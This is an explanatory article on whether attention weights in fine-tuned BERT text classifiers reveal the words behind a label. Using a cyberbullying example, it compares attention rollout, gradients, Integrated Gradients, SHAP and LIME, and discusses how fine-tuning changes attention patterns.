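# Do attention weights in fine-tuned transformers show the features a classifier uses?

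## Fine-tuned classifiers, attention weights and the three questions

A text classifier assigns each text one label from a fixed list, such as "bullying" or "not bullying". Since about 2018, a common way to build one has been to start with a transformer, a kind of neural network, already trained on a very large body of text, and train it a little further on labelled examples. Transformers contain attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each token (roughly, each word or punctuation mark) contributes when the network updates its representation of another. Because the weights attach to words, they might show which words settled the label. But researchers have often found much of the weight on punctuation, separator tokens and function words like "the" and "is", even in classifiers that do well on their own test sets. The classifiers may have learned something odd, the weights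 may not show which words settled the label, or both.

Cyberbullying detection is a good test case because we can guess from the task which words should matter. In *Can attention-based transformers explain or interpret cyberbullying detection?*, Verma, Milosevic and Davis (2022) started from the guess that a classifier which had learned about bullying would put high attention on nouns, adjectives, pronouns and words of negative sentiment. The networks involved are small and old by present standards, but people still build detectors with them. *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Healthcare and Mental Health Through Early Cyberbullying Detection?* (2026) compares two of them, BERT-base and the closely related RoBERTa-base, and reports that they perform similarly.

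### From a post to a label

Suppose somebody writes "you idiot ." and a classifier labels the post as bullying. The example has a space before the full stop because Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and colleagues (2021) put one between words and punctuation when they prepared their data for *Does BERT Pay Attention to Cyberbullying?* How does the classifier produce that label?

The classifier starts from BERT, a transformer that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced. It first splits the post into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000, which contains common words whole and rarer ones in pieces. BERT also adds a special token, [CLS], to the start of every text and another, [SEP], to the end, so the post becomes five tokens: [CLS], "you", "idiot", "." and [SEP]. Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of 768 numbers that encodes the token and its position. Twelve layers of computation,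 one after another, then revise the five vectors.

The layers' behavior depends on about 110 million adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set in two stages. The first stage, pretraining, needs no labels and is unrelated to insults. Devlin and colleagues took 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia, picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a blank, and trained the network to recover the originals from the words on either side. They also trained it to tell whether the second of two passages had really followed the first.

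The second stage is fine-tuning, further training on labelled examples of one task. It adds very little to the network. Call the vector at [CLS] after the last layer $C$. The classifier multiplies $C$ by a new matrix $W$, which has one row of 768 numbers per label, and so gets one score per label. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. In symbols the output is

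$$\mathrm{softmax}(CW^{T}).$$

If "bullying" scores 1.5 and "not bullying" scores −0.5, the post gets a probability of 0.88 for bullying. With two labels, $W$ holds only 1,536 numbers, but fine-tuning also adjusts all the model's other weights, so it can change what happens in every layer. Elsafoury and colleagues put a single linear layer of this kind on top of the model and made ten passes over the training posts in each of their five datasets.

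The words of the post influence the label only through $C$, so any information from "idiot" has to reach the [CLS] position somewhere in the twelve layers. Attention is the only operation in the network that moves information between positions. This is the best reason to expect attention weights to be informative, and it has some merit.

### What an attention weight is

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the formula that BERT inherited:

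$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

A *head* is one computation of this kind, with its own learned parameters. It multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per token. The product $QK^{T}$ compares every query with every key and yields one score for each ordered pair of tokens. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a query (64 in BERT-base), keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would push softmax into a region where training makes little progress. Softmax then converts each row of scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1, and the head uses these weights to average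 the values.

A small case makes this concrete. Leave out the special tokens for a moment and take the row that belongs to "idiot". Say its scaled scores are 1 for "you", 0 for "idiot" itself and 2 for the full stop. Softmax gives

$$(0.24,\; 0.09,\; 0.67).$$

The head's output for "idiot" is therefore 0.24 times the value vector of "you", plus 0.09 times its own, plus 0.67 times the full stop's, so "idiot" is said to attend mostly to the full stop. People do mix up rows and columns. The row for "idiot" shows how much information it draws from each token, while its column shows how much the other tokens draw from it. The numbers in a column need not sum to 1.

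The token "idiot" keeps its own content even though its attention weight on itself is only 0.09. A layer runs several heads in parallel, joins their outputs, and adds the result to the vector the token already had, whatever the attention weights are. A small network then processes each position separately before the next layer begins.

BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) extracted one square map of weights for each head in each layer, which makes 144 maps per text. That is 3,600 weights for the five tokens of the running example and about 2.4 million for a post of 128 tokens. These are too many to inspect individually, so any picture of "the attention" in a classifier requires choosing which heads and layers to average and which to leave out, and different choices can give different pictures.

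A common choice is the [CLS] row of the last layer, since the classifier takes its decision from that position. Here are invented but realistic weights for the running example:

| [CLS] | you | idiot | . | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

A person asked why the post is bullying would point to "idiot" and probably "you". Elsafoury and colleagues noticed in their data that a swear word on its own is often not an attack on anyone, while the same word followed by "you" is. A function word like "you" can therefore be a good clue, unlike "the". But the map has 0.70 of its weight on a full stop and a separator. Kovaleva and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned BERT on seven general language tasks. In the last layer, [CLS] gave most weight to [SEP] on four tasks and, as far as they could tell from inspecting maps by hand, to punctuation on the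 other three. None of the seven was a bullying task, but Verma and colleagues also saw this kind of pattern in their classifiers for tweets and gaming forums, where auxiliaries, determiners and conjunctions had higher average attention than adjectives, verbs and nouns at almost every layer.

The classifier may still have used the insult, since the same row of attention weights fits three explanations. First, the vector at the full stop has been mixed with those of other tokens eleven times by the last layer, so it may carry a good deal of information about "idiot". Second, the full stop's value vector may be so small that a weight of 0.30 on it hardly changes the result. Third, the classifier may have learned to associate a full stop after a space with bullying because the two happened to occur together in the training data.

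### Why people look at attention at all

People use attention weights to explain classifiers mostly because the weights are readily available. The network computes them to produce a label, so they are available after the forward pass, the single run from text to output. Other ways of scoring words need extra work, such as computing gradients or running the classifier again with words removed. Attention weights are also easy to draw, as shaded words or as lines of varying thickness between tokens, with tools such as BertViz. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned more interpretable models as a possible "side benefit" of their design, because some attention heads seemed to follow the grammar of a sentence.

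*Improving Cyberbully Detection with User Interaction* (2020) explicitly treats attention weights as importance scores for the comments in a thread, assuming that comments with higher weights are more likely to be the bullying ones. In the bullying thread it displays, the comments with humiliating words do get higher weights. But the illustration consists of only two threads, one with bullying and one without, and it tests only whether the weights look right to a reader.

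### Three questions, not one

In the literature, an explanation's *plausibility* is how right it looks to a reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish this from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its output. They criticize many researchers for conflating the two, which they consider dangerous because a judge who relies on a convincing but false explanation of why a program predicted reoffending is worse off than one with no explanation.

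For attention, the first question is whether the weight falls on the words that people would mark as the reason for the label. Researchers can answer it by collecting these marks, known as human rationales, and measuring how closely the attention weights agree with them. The second question is whether the prediction depends on the attended words, which human judgment can't settle. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people could see whether an explanation was faithful, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Researchers instead have to change the text or the network and observe the output. These tests are still indirect, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because the available tests make different assumptions and their results vary with the task and the model.

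The third question is whether the classifier keeps working on text from another platform. One can answer it by testing the classifier on labelled posts from that platform, without inspecting the network or explaining its predictions. In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, Pall and Yadav (2026) tested three classifiers of mental-health posts whose AUC was 0.983 to 0.987 on text like their training data. (AUC measures how well a classifier ranks cases of a class above the rest; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.) AUC fell by 30 to 35% on Reddit and by 38 to 40% on Twitter, to between about 0.6 and 0.7.

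Answering yes to one of the three questions leaves the other two open. A classifier may use the right words, show them in its attention weights, or generalise well to new data, without doing the other two. *BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for each question.

To make attention more plausible, Herrewijnen and colleagues trained classifiers with an added penalty that pushed attention towards the words annotators had marked. They then scored the words with SHAP, a method that estimates each word's effect on the output by varying which words are present. Closer agreement between attention and the annotators' marks did not come with closer agreement between the SHAP scores and those marks. Herrewijnen and colleagues leave open whether the classifiers' decisions had barely changed or SHAP had missed the change. In either case, the closer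 match between attention and the marks does not settle whether attention shows the features a classifier uses.

In another experiment, they altered half of 500 film reviews so that sentences ended in "!" if the review was positive and "?" if it was negative. BERT fine-tuned on this mixture had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 1.00 on reviews with the same planted marks, 0.83 on reviews with their original punctuation, and 0.00 when the marks were swapped. A map that put all its weight on "!" and "?" would be faithful to how this classifier handles reviews with planted marks, even though no annotator would have marked those tokens. Dependence on a shortcut, a feature that goes with the label in the training data but not in general, was ruinous only when the shortcut pointed to the wrong label. Predicting whether that will happen on another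 platform requires some knowledge of the platform.

The remaining case is a classifier that does well on text from other sources. Pushing attention towards the annotators' words often improved results on outside datasets, particularly when there were only 100 or 200 training examples. For example, training on film reviews this way often gave better results on other kinds of review. But pushing attention towards random words, chosen where possible from those no annotator had marked, often helped about as much. Herrewijnen and colleagues think the penalty works mainly as noise that stops the network from memorising its training set. Results on outside datasets did not improve when they trained on HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset and the closest of their four to cyberbullying. Where results did improve, good performance on new text was not evidence that attention fell on the words a person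 would choose, or that the prediction depended on the words that received attention.

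## How a word gets a score: attention, gradients and removal

Comparing attention with an annotator's marks, or with the effect of removing a word, requires a single score for each word. BERT-base produces 144 square matrices of attention weights, which researchers can reduce to one score per word in several ways. Other methods leave attention out and compute scores from gradients or from altered copies of the text. Different methods can rank the same words in opposite orders even when applied correctly, because they measure different things.

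### Choosing rows, heads and layers

Write $A^{(l,h)}$ for the matrix of head $h$ in layer $l$, so that $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The simplest recipe takes the [CLS] row of the last layer and averages it over the twelve heads:

$$s_j=\frac{1}{12}\sum_{h=1}^{12}A^{(12,h)}_{\mathrm{CLS},\,j}.$$

The classifier predicts the label from this position, but the recipe also assumes that position $j$ still represents word $j$ after eleven layers of mixing. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to estimate how much of each vector in BERT comes from each input word. A word's share of the vector at its own position fell with every layer, though it usually remained the largest. So a weight on the position of "idiot" is a weight on a mixture of words, to which "idiot" probably contributes the most.

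Averaging over heads also assumes that all twelve matter equally. If one head gives "idiot" a weight of 0.96 and the other eleven give it nothing, the average is 0.08, whether the classifier relies on that head entirely or not at all.

Many people also average over layers, either all twelve or a chosen few. This treats weights in layer 2 and layer 12 as comparable, although the vectors that the two layers mix are very different. There is no standard choice. Herrewijnen and colleagues reviewed studies that train attention directly and found that they usually work on the [CLS] row but differ in which heads and layers they use. Some use every head in every layer, some use a fraction of the heads in each layer, and some use only the last layer.

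A different recipe ignores [CLS] and asks how much attention a word receives from all $n$ tokens, which is the average of its column:

$$r_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}A_{ij}.$$

Averaging each column is a reasonable way to find which tokens attract attention in general. As an explanation of a label, it has a serious flaw in the last layer, where only the [CLS] row can affect the output. The other rows supply nearly all of the column average, but they only produce vectors that the classifier discards, so replacing them with arbitrary numbers would not change any prediction.

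### Following attention down to the words

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed *attention rollout* to deal with the mixing. It traces the weights back through every layer to the input, where each position still holds a single word.

Recall that a layer adds the output of attention to the vector that each token already had. If we pretend that attention averages the vectors themselves, without transforming them first, then a layer turns the matrix of token vectors $V$ into $V+AV=(A+I)V$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Dividing by 2 makes the rows sum to 1 again. Rollout averages the heads in each layer, forms this adjusted matrix, and multiplies the results with the last layer on the left:

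$$R=\hat A_{L}\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots\hat A_{1},\qquad \hat A_l=\tfrac12\,(A_l+I).$$

The word scores are the [CLS] row of $R$.

Two tokens and two layers are enough to see what this does. Let the attention matrices be

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

The adjusted matrices are then

$$\hat A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.05&0.95\end{pmatrix},$$

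and the first row of $\hat A_2\hat A_1$ is

$$(0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.2,\;\;0.75\times0.1+0.25\times0.8)=(0.725,\;0.275).$$

Each product in this line corresponds to one path through the network. The path that stays at token 1's position through both layers contributes 0.675 of the 0.725, and the path through token 2's position contributes the remaining 0.05.

The last layer alone gives the two tokens 0.5 each. The column averages of that layer are 0.3 and 0.7. The same two matrices can therefore give equal scores, a clearly higher score for the first token, or a clearly higher score for the second. Smaller choices also change the scores. Leaving out the identity matrix changes the rollout row to (0.6, 0.4), and multiplying in the wrong order changes it to (0.68, 0.32).

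Abnar and Zuidema also proposed *attention flow*, which treats the adjusted weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow that could reach each input word. A path's value is therefore its smallest weight instead of the product of its weights. In the example, the flows are 0.95 and 0.35. They rank the tokens in the same order as rollout, and dividing them by their total gives almost the same scores. On real networks, flow spreads its scores over more words than rollout does, and people rarely use it because it is slow.

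Rollout relies on large simplifications. It gives the old vector and the attention output equal shares in every layer, whatever their actual sizes, and ignores the value matrices and the small network that processes each position between attention steps. Abnar and Zuidema themselves warned about their simplifying assumptions, and *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) says that rollout describes only propagation through attention, not how the token vectors actually evolve.

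Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) pointed out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that rollout also gives the same scores whichever class one asks about, and that it cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Rollout adds up contributions that should cancel, so in "you are not an idiot", a large attention weight on "not" raises that word's score even if the word makes the classifier less likely to predict "bullying".

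### What a weight multiplies

An attention weight is only half of what a head adds to a token. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrote the output of a head at position $i$ as

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O,$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the vector at position $j$ after the head's value and output transformations. Their score is the length of the product, $\lVert\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\rVert$, which stays small when a large weight meets a very short vector.

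How much this changes depends on how unequal the vectors are. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT-base, before any fine-tuning, and found that the standard deviation of vector length, $\lVert f(x)\rVert$, within a head averaged 22% of the mean. In the most uneven head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but rarity had almost no correlation with attention weight (0.06). BERT therefore seems to reduce the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors, which a map of attention weights can't show. Separators and punctuation also have short vectors, despite their large weights.

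The norm ignores direction, so a word can score highly even if its vector points in a direction the classifier doesn't use, or if another vector cancels it out. The score also describes only one layer at a time, so it still has the problem that each position mixes information from several words.

Relating attention weights to a label requires gradients. The gradient of the "bullying" score with respect to an attention weight measures how fast the score would change if only that weight increased slightly. Chefer and colleagues combined these gradients with *relevance propagation*, which assigns a relevance of 1 to the chosen label and passes it back through the network layer by layer. Each unit in the network divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays constant. In transformers, however, multiplying two computed matrices changes the total,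 and the additions around each attention step can produce very large scores of opposite sign. The method needs an extra normalisation to control both problems.

A simpler version followed from Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. It drops relevance propagation and computes for each layer

$$\bar A=\mathbb{E}_h\!\left[(\nabla A\odot A)^{+}\right].$$

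Here $\nabla A$ holds the gradient of the chosen label's score with respect to each attention weight, $\odot$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, the plus sign sets negative entries to zero, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over heads. A running matrix $R$ starts as the identity, and each layer in turn updates it:

$$R\leftarrow R+\bar A R.$$

The [CLS] row again gives the word scores. The update is the same as in rollout, except that it uses gradient-weighted attention instead of raw attention. This fixes several of the faults above. Heads that do not affect the label contribute nothing to the average, and neither do the useless rows of the last layer, whose gradients are exactly zero.

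The method instead assumes that a gradient, which describes the effect of a tiny change, is a fair guide to how much a weight matters as a whole. It also sets negative entries to zero, which removes evidence against the label, so the "not" in the earlier example may not appear at all in a map for "bullying".

### Learning the recipe from people's marks

All of these recipes are formulas fixed in advance. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, trained a small network, ExpNet, to find one. For each token, ExpNet takes 24 numbers from the last layer of a fine-tuned BERT: the attention weights from [CLS] to the token and from the token back to [CLS] in each of the twelve heads. These pass through a hidden layer of 16 units to a single output between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that a person would mark the token as a reason for the label. ExpNet has 417 adjustable numbers, and training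 it does not change BERT.

Mihaila trained ExpNet on two of three tasks (film-review sentiment, grammatical acceptability and hate speech) and tested it on the third. When the held-out task was hate speech, using the HateXplain dataset, ExpNet's F1 score for overlap with the words people had marked was 0.473. Averaged last-layer attention scored 0.362, rollout 0.356, the best of the twelve established methods 0.396, and random marking 0.293. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced the training marks for sentiment and grammar, so ExpNet was trained on no human rationales for this test.

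The margin probably overstates ExpNet's advantage. Mihaila made every established method mark the same number of tokens in each text, nine on HateXplain, while ExpNet could mark any number. On a measure based only on the ranking of tokens, some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on hate speech and on grammar. On grammar, random marking (0.387) beat all twelve established methods, so a lead over them is less impressive.

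A version of ExpNet with half of its inputs, using only the weights from each token to [CLS], reached 0.503 on HateXplain, better than the full network. These last-layer weights are outside the [CLS] row, so they cannot affect the label. The score that agreed best with people's marks was therefore built entirely from numbers that played no part in the prediction. This follows from ExpNet's training, which teaches it to predict what people would mark and includes no information about what the classifier used.

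### Scores that leave attention out

The oldest alternative is *gradient saliency*. Let $F(x)$ be the classifier's output for the chosen label and $x_i$ the input vector of word $i$. The gradient $\partial F/\partial x_i$ has 768 entries, one for each number in the vector, and people reduce it to a single score either by taking its length or by multiplying it with the vector itself:

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\right\rVert\qquad\text{or}\qquad x_i\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

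The gradient's length measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the word's vector. The product of the gradient and the word's vector (*gradient times input*) estimates what the word contributes to the output. For a linear model, this estimate is exact, apart from the constant term.

Because neural networks are not linear, a gradient can miss a feature that determines the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a small example, a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so saliency gives $x$ a score of zero, although $x$ is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0. A classifier that assigns "bullying" a probability of 99.9% has much the same problem, because that probability can hardly rise any further.

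Their remedy, *Integrated Gradients*, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

For text, the baseline is often a vector of zeros for every word, and a word's score is the sum over the 768 entries of its vector. In the small example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the way from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so the integral is 0.5 and $x$ gets the full credit, $2\times0.5=1$. In general, the scores add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called *completeness*. The method takes 20 to 300 gradient computations per text.

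The choice of baseline matters because the scores explain only the difference between the text and that baseline. Neither a row of zero vectors nor the blends along the line are actual texts. The straight line is also a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that it is the only path that treats interchangeable inputs alike, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Their paper gives four corrected sets of conditions that do single out the method.

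*Removal* needs no calculus. Delete word $i$, or put a placeholder in its place, run the classifier again, and take the difference:

$$r_i=F(x)-F(x_{\setminus i}).$$

Abnar and Zuidema evaluated their own method by comparing its scores with those from the placeholder version of removal. In a small transformer that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural, the rank correlation with removal scores was 0.29 for last-layer attention and 0.71 for rollout. For a sentiment classifier, they compared attention-based scores only with gradients, and the correlations were all low: 0.09 for attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

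A known weakness of removing one word at a time is that it can underrate words with similar meanings. If a post says "you idiot, you moron", the classifier's confidence may not change when either insult is removed, because the other remains, so both can score close to zero.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, gets around this by removing words in every combination. Let $v(S)$ be the classifier's output when only the words in the set $S$ are present, and let $N$ be the set of all $n$ words. The score of word $i$ is its Shapley value, an idea from the theory of how players should share what they earn together:

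$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The Shapley value of word $i$ is the average change in the output when that word is added, taken over all orders in which the words can be added one by one. The scores add up to the difference between the output for the full text and for no words. Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive scores that match the output in this way, are zero for absent features, and never fall when a model changes so that the feature contributes more.

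This uniqueness depends on how one defines an absent word, which the theorem leaves open. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected output given the words that remain. Estimating this properly would require averaging over all the plausible ways to fill the gaps, so in practice people fill them as if words were independent of each other, or insert a placeholder. A post of 20 words also has 1,048,576 combinations of present and absent words, so programs must sample them.

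LIME also works from many altered copies of a text. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, delete random sets of words, record the classifier's output for each copy $z$, and fit a linear model $g$ that predicts the output from which words are present:

$$\min_{g}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(F(z)-g(z)\big)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original, where $D$ is a measure of distance and $\sigma$ is the width of the neighbourhood. The linear model's coefficients are the word scores, and LIME keeps only a fixed number of words so that a person can read the result. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out text. One of the top words was "Posting", part of the message headers, which appeared in 22%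 of the training posts, nearly all of them about atheism.

LIME assumes that the classifier is close to linear near the text in question, though Ribeiro and colleagues accept that sometimes no linear model will fit. Lundberg and Lee showed that, with particular weights, the same kind of linear fit returns the Shapley values that SHAP uses as scores. LIME's usual weights were a rule of thumb, and with them the scores need not add up to the classifier's output.

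### One post, several rankings

A toy version of the running example shows how far these scores can diverge. Suppose a classifier has one layer and one head, and that [CLS] attends only to the three tokens of "you idiot ." with weights $a=(0.2,\,0.1,\,0.7)$. Suppose too that each unit of attention on a token adds a fixed amount to the "bullying" score, $c=(0.5,\,4,\,0)$. The numbers are invented. The score is

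$$s=\sum_j a_jc_j=0.2\times0.5+0.1\times4+0.7\times0=0.5.$$

The full stop has the highest attention weight. The weighted contributions $a_jc_j$ are 0.1, 0.4 and 0, so by that measure "idiot" ranks first and the full stop contributes nothing.

Now remove the full stop. Attention weights must sum to 1, so the 0.7 goes to the remaining words in proportion to what they had, giving "you" 0.67 and "idiot" 0.33. The score rises to

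$$0.67\times0.5+0.33\times4=1.67.$$

The removal score of the full stop is therefore $0.5-1.67=-1.17$. It is the largest change of all, and it runs in the opposite direction from what a reader of the attention map would expect. In general, removing token $i$ from this toy lowers the score by

$$\frac{a_i\,(c_i-s)}{1-a_i},$$

so a token gets credit only if it contributes more per unit of attention than the average of the whole text. For "you" the two are equal, both 0.5, and its removal score is exactly zero.

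| Score | you | idiot | . |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Weighted contribution | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Removal, weights renormalised | 0.00 | 0.39 | −1.17 |
| Shapley value, weights renormalised | −0.20 | 1.74 | −1.04 |
| Linear fit to all eight versions, equally weighted | −0.43 | 1.51 | −1.26 |

The last two rows use zero as the score of an empty text. The Shapley values add up to 0.5, the full text's score, as they should. The linear fit, a simplified LIME, predicts 0.82 for the full text, an example of the mismatch Lundberg and Lee described.

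Each row measures something different. The attention weight is a token's share of the mixture. The weighted contribution is what that share adds to the score when the rest of the mixture is held fixed. Removal measures how the classifier would score a different text, in which the remaining words share all the attention. The full stop contributes nothing to the score, but it takes up 70% of the attention and so dilutes the insult. Whether that makes it important depends on whether we compare it with no token at all or with another token in the same place that contributes nothing.

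The other methods depend on the same choice. If an absent word keeps its attention weight but contributes zero, the Shapley values become 0.1, 0.4 and 0, identical to the weighted contributions, and "you" now counts slightly for bullying instead of slightly against it. Integrated Gradients gives the same numbers if attention stays fixed and the baseline sets every contribution to zero. Plain gradients rank the words differently depending on which variable is differentiated. The gradient of $s$ with respect to the contributions $c$ is the attention vector $a$, which ranks the full stop first, while the gradient with respect to the attention weights is $c$, which ranks "idiot" first.

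A real BERT is more complicated than this, because deleting a word changes the vectors of all the others from the first layer on, and a placeholder receives attention of its own. The methods still disagree. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six of them on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that no method is free of assumptions, and that word scores mean little without the reference point and the rule for absent features that produced them. Some experiments test particular methods against each other, but no experiment can remove disagreement that arises because the methods measure different things.

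### When other weights would give the same output

Another reason to doubt attention weights is mathematical. Quite different weights can produce the same output, which makes it hard to say that any particular set of weights caused it. In the toy example, changing the weights to 0.60 on "you", 0.05 on "idiot" and 0.35 on the full stop leaves the score at $0.30+0.20+0=0.5$, but "you" now has the largest weight.

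Brunner and colleagues worked out when this can happen in a real head. Let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the transformed vectors $f(x_j)$, leaving out the constant terms, so that the head's output is $AT$. The value vectors in BERT-base have 64 entries, so the rank of $T$ (the number of rows that are independent of each other) is at most 64, however long the text. With more than 64 tokens, some rows must be combinations of others, and there are changes $\tilde A$ to the weights for which

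$$(A+\tilde A)\,T=AT.$$

The new weights must also be valid attention weights. Each row must sum to 1, which uses up one more dimension, so the argument guarantees alternatives for inputs of 66 or more tokens. The weights can stay positive because softmax never gives an exact zero, which leaves room for a small change in any direction. Since the head's output is identical, every later layer and the final label are identical too.

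For texts of 64 tokens or fewer, however, the output determines the weights uniquely if the rows of $T$ are independent. The five tokens of "you idiot ." will normally have independent rows. In the toy example, the output doesn't determine the weights because each token's contribution is a single number, and three tokens are too many for one dimension.

Brunner and colleagues proposed *effective attention*, which subtracts from $A$ its projection onto the changes to $A$ that have no effect on the output. In the toy example, this leaves 0.015, 0.123 and 0, which ranks "idiot" first. On Wikipedia passages, effective and ordinary attention were the same up to 64 tokens and then differed more as the texts got longer. Effective attention weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection that avoids this.

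A trained BERT computes its attention weights from queries and keys, so it produces only one of the alternative sets for a given text. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) criticizes Brunner and colleagues for leaving this step out, and finds that once it is included, whether the weights are unique depends heavily on the length of the key vectors. Some of the alternatives in the proof may therefore be weights that no query could produce. The proof also doesn't show how much the alternatives differ, and some may rank the words in the same order.

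This objection therefore matters little for short posts, but even a unique set of weights can fall mostly on a token that does not affect the label.

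## What fine-tuning changes in attention, and why separators receive so much of it

BERT attends heavily to separators before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning leaves most of this in place. When [SEP] dominates the attention map of a bullying classifier, much of the pattern probably comes from pretraining, which used no bullying labels.

### Before and after fine-tuning

Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on seven tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English language tests. In six of them, the model judges a pair of texts. It decides whether two sentences or questions mean the same (MRPC and QQP), how similar two sentences are (STS-B), whether one sentence follows from another (RTE and MNLI), or whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). Only SST-2, in which the model decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, resembles labelling single posts.

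Kovaleva and colleagues compared each head's map of attention weights before and after fine-tuning by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the weights keep the same proportions. Attention changed most in the last two layers on every task except QQP. Fine-tuning also raised scores by 35.9 points on average, and they concluded that these two layers encode the task-specific features behind the gain. Their conclusion is plausible, but fine-tuning also adjusts the output layer and all the other weights, and the comparison doesn't show which of these changes raised the scores.

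Cosine similarity is also insensitive to changes in small weights. Suppose a head's row over "you", "idiot" and [SEP] goes from (0.08, 0.02, 0.90) to (0.02, 0.08, 0.90). The weight on "idiot" has quadrupled, but the similarity between the two rows is 0.996. If [SEP] contributes almost nothing to the head's output, that output has changed a lot even though the attention map looks nearly the same.

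Kovaleva and colleagues expected some heads to favour particular kinds of word. Such a head would produce a vertical stripe on its attention map, because every token would give a large weight to the same column. For each head, they added up the weight on nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects, negation words and special tokens, adjusted for text length, and compared the totals with those of pretrained BERT. On every task, the stripes lay almost entirely on [CLS] in the earlier layers and on [SEP] in the later ones. Some heads gave more weight after fine-tuning to nouns and direct objects (on MRPC, RTE and QQP) or to negation (on QNLI), but these weights were negligible next to those on the special tokens. Kovaleva and colleagues therefore attribute the stripes mostly to pretraining.

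They also estimated how many maps could hold linguistic information. They labelled about 400 maps by hand, trained a small network to sort the rest, and set aside every map with a simple pattern, such as attention to special tokens or to neighbouring words. Between 32% (MRPC) and 61% (QQP) of the maps remained, which is an upper limit on the share that could hold linguistic information.

Their last experiment switched heads off by setting every weight in a head to $1/L$ for a text of $L$ tokens, and scores often rose. The largest gain from switching off a single head ranged from 0.1 points on STS-B to 1.2 points on MRPC. On MRPC and RTE, even switching off a random head helped on average. Switching off the whole first layer added 3.2 points on RTE, while switching off a layer could lower scores by up to 0.2 points on QNLI and MNLI. RTE is the smallest of the seven datasets, so its 3.2-point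 gain may be partly luck, as may any gain found by trying 144 heads.

Setting a head's weights equal is a poor way to switch it off if it puts nearly all its weight on [SEP]. If the head was adding almost nothing, it now adds an average of every word in the text. The experiment shows that BERT can often work without a head's learned pattern, but it doesn't show that BERT can work without the head itself.

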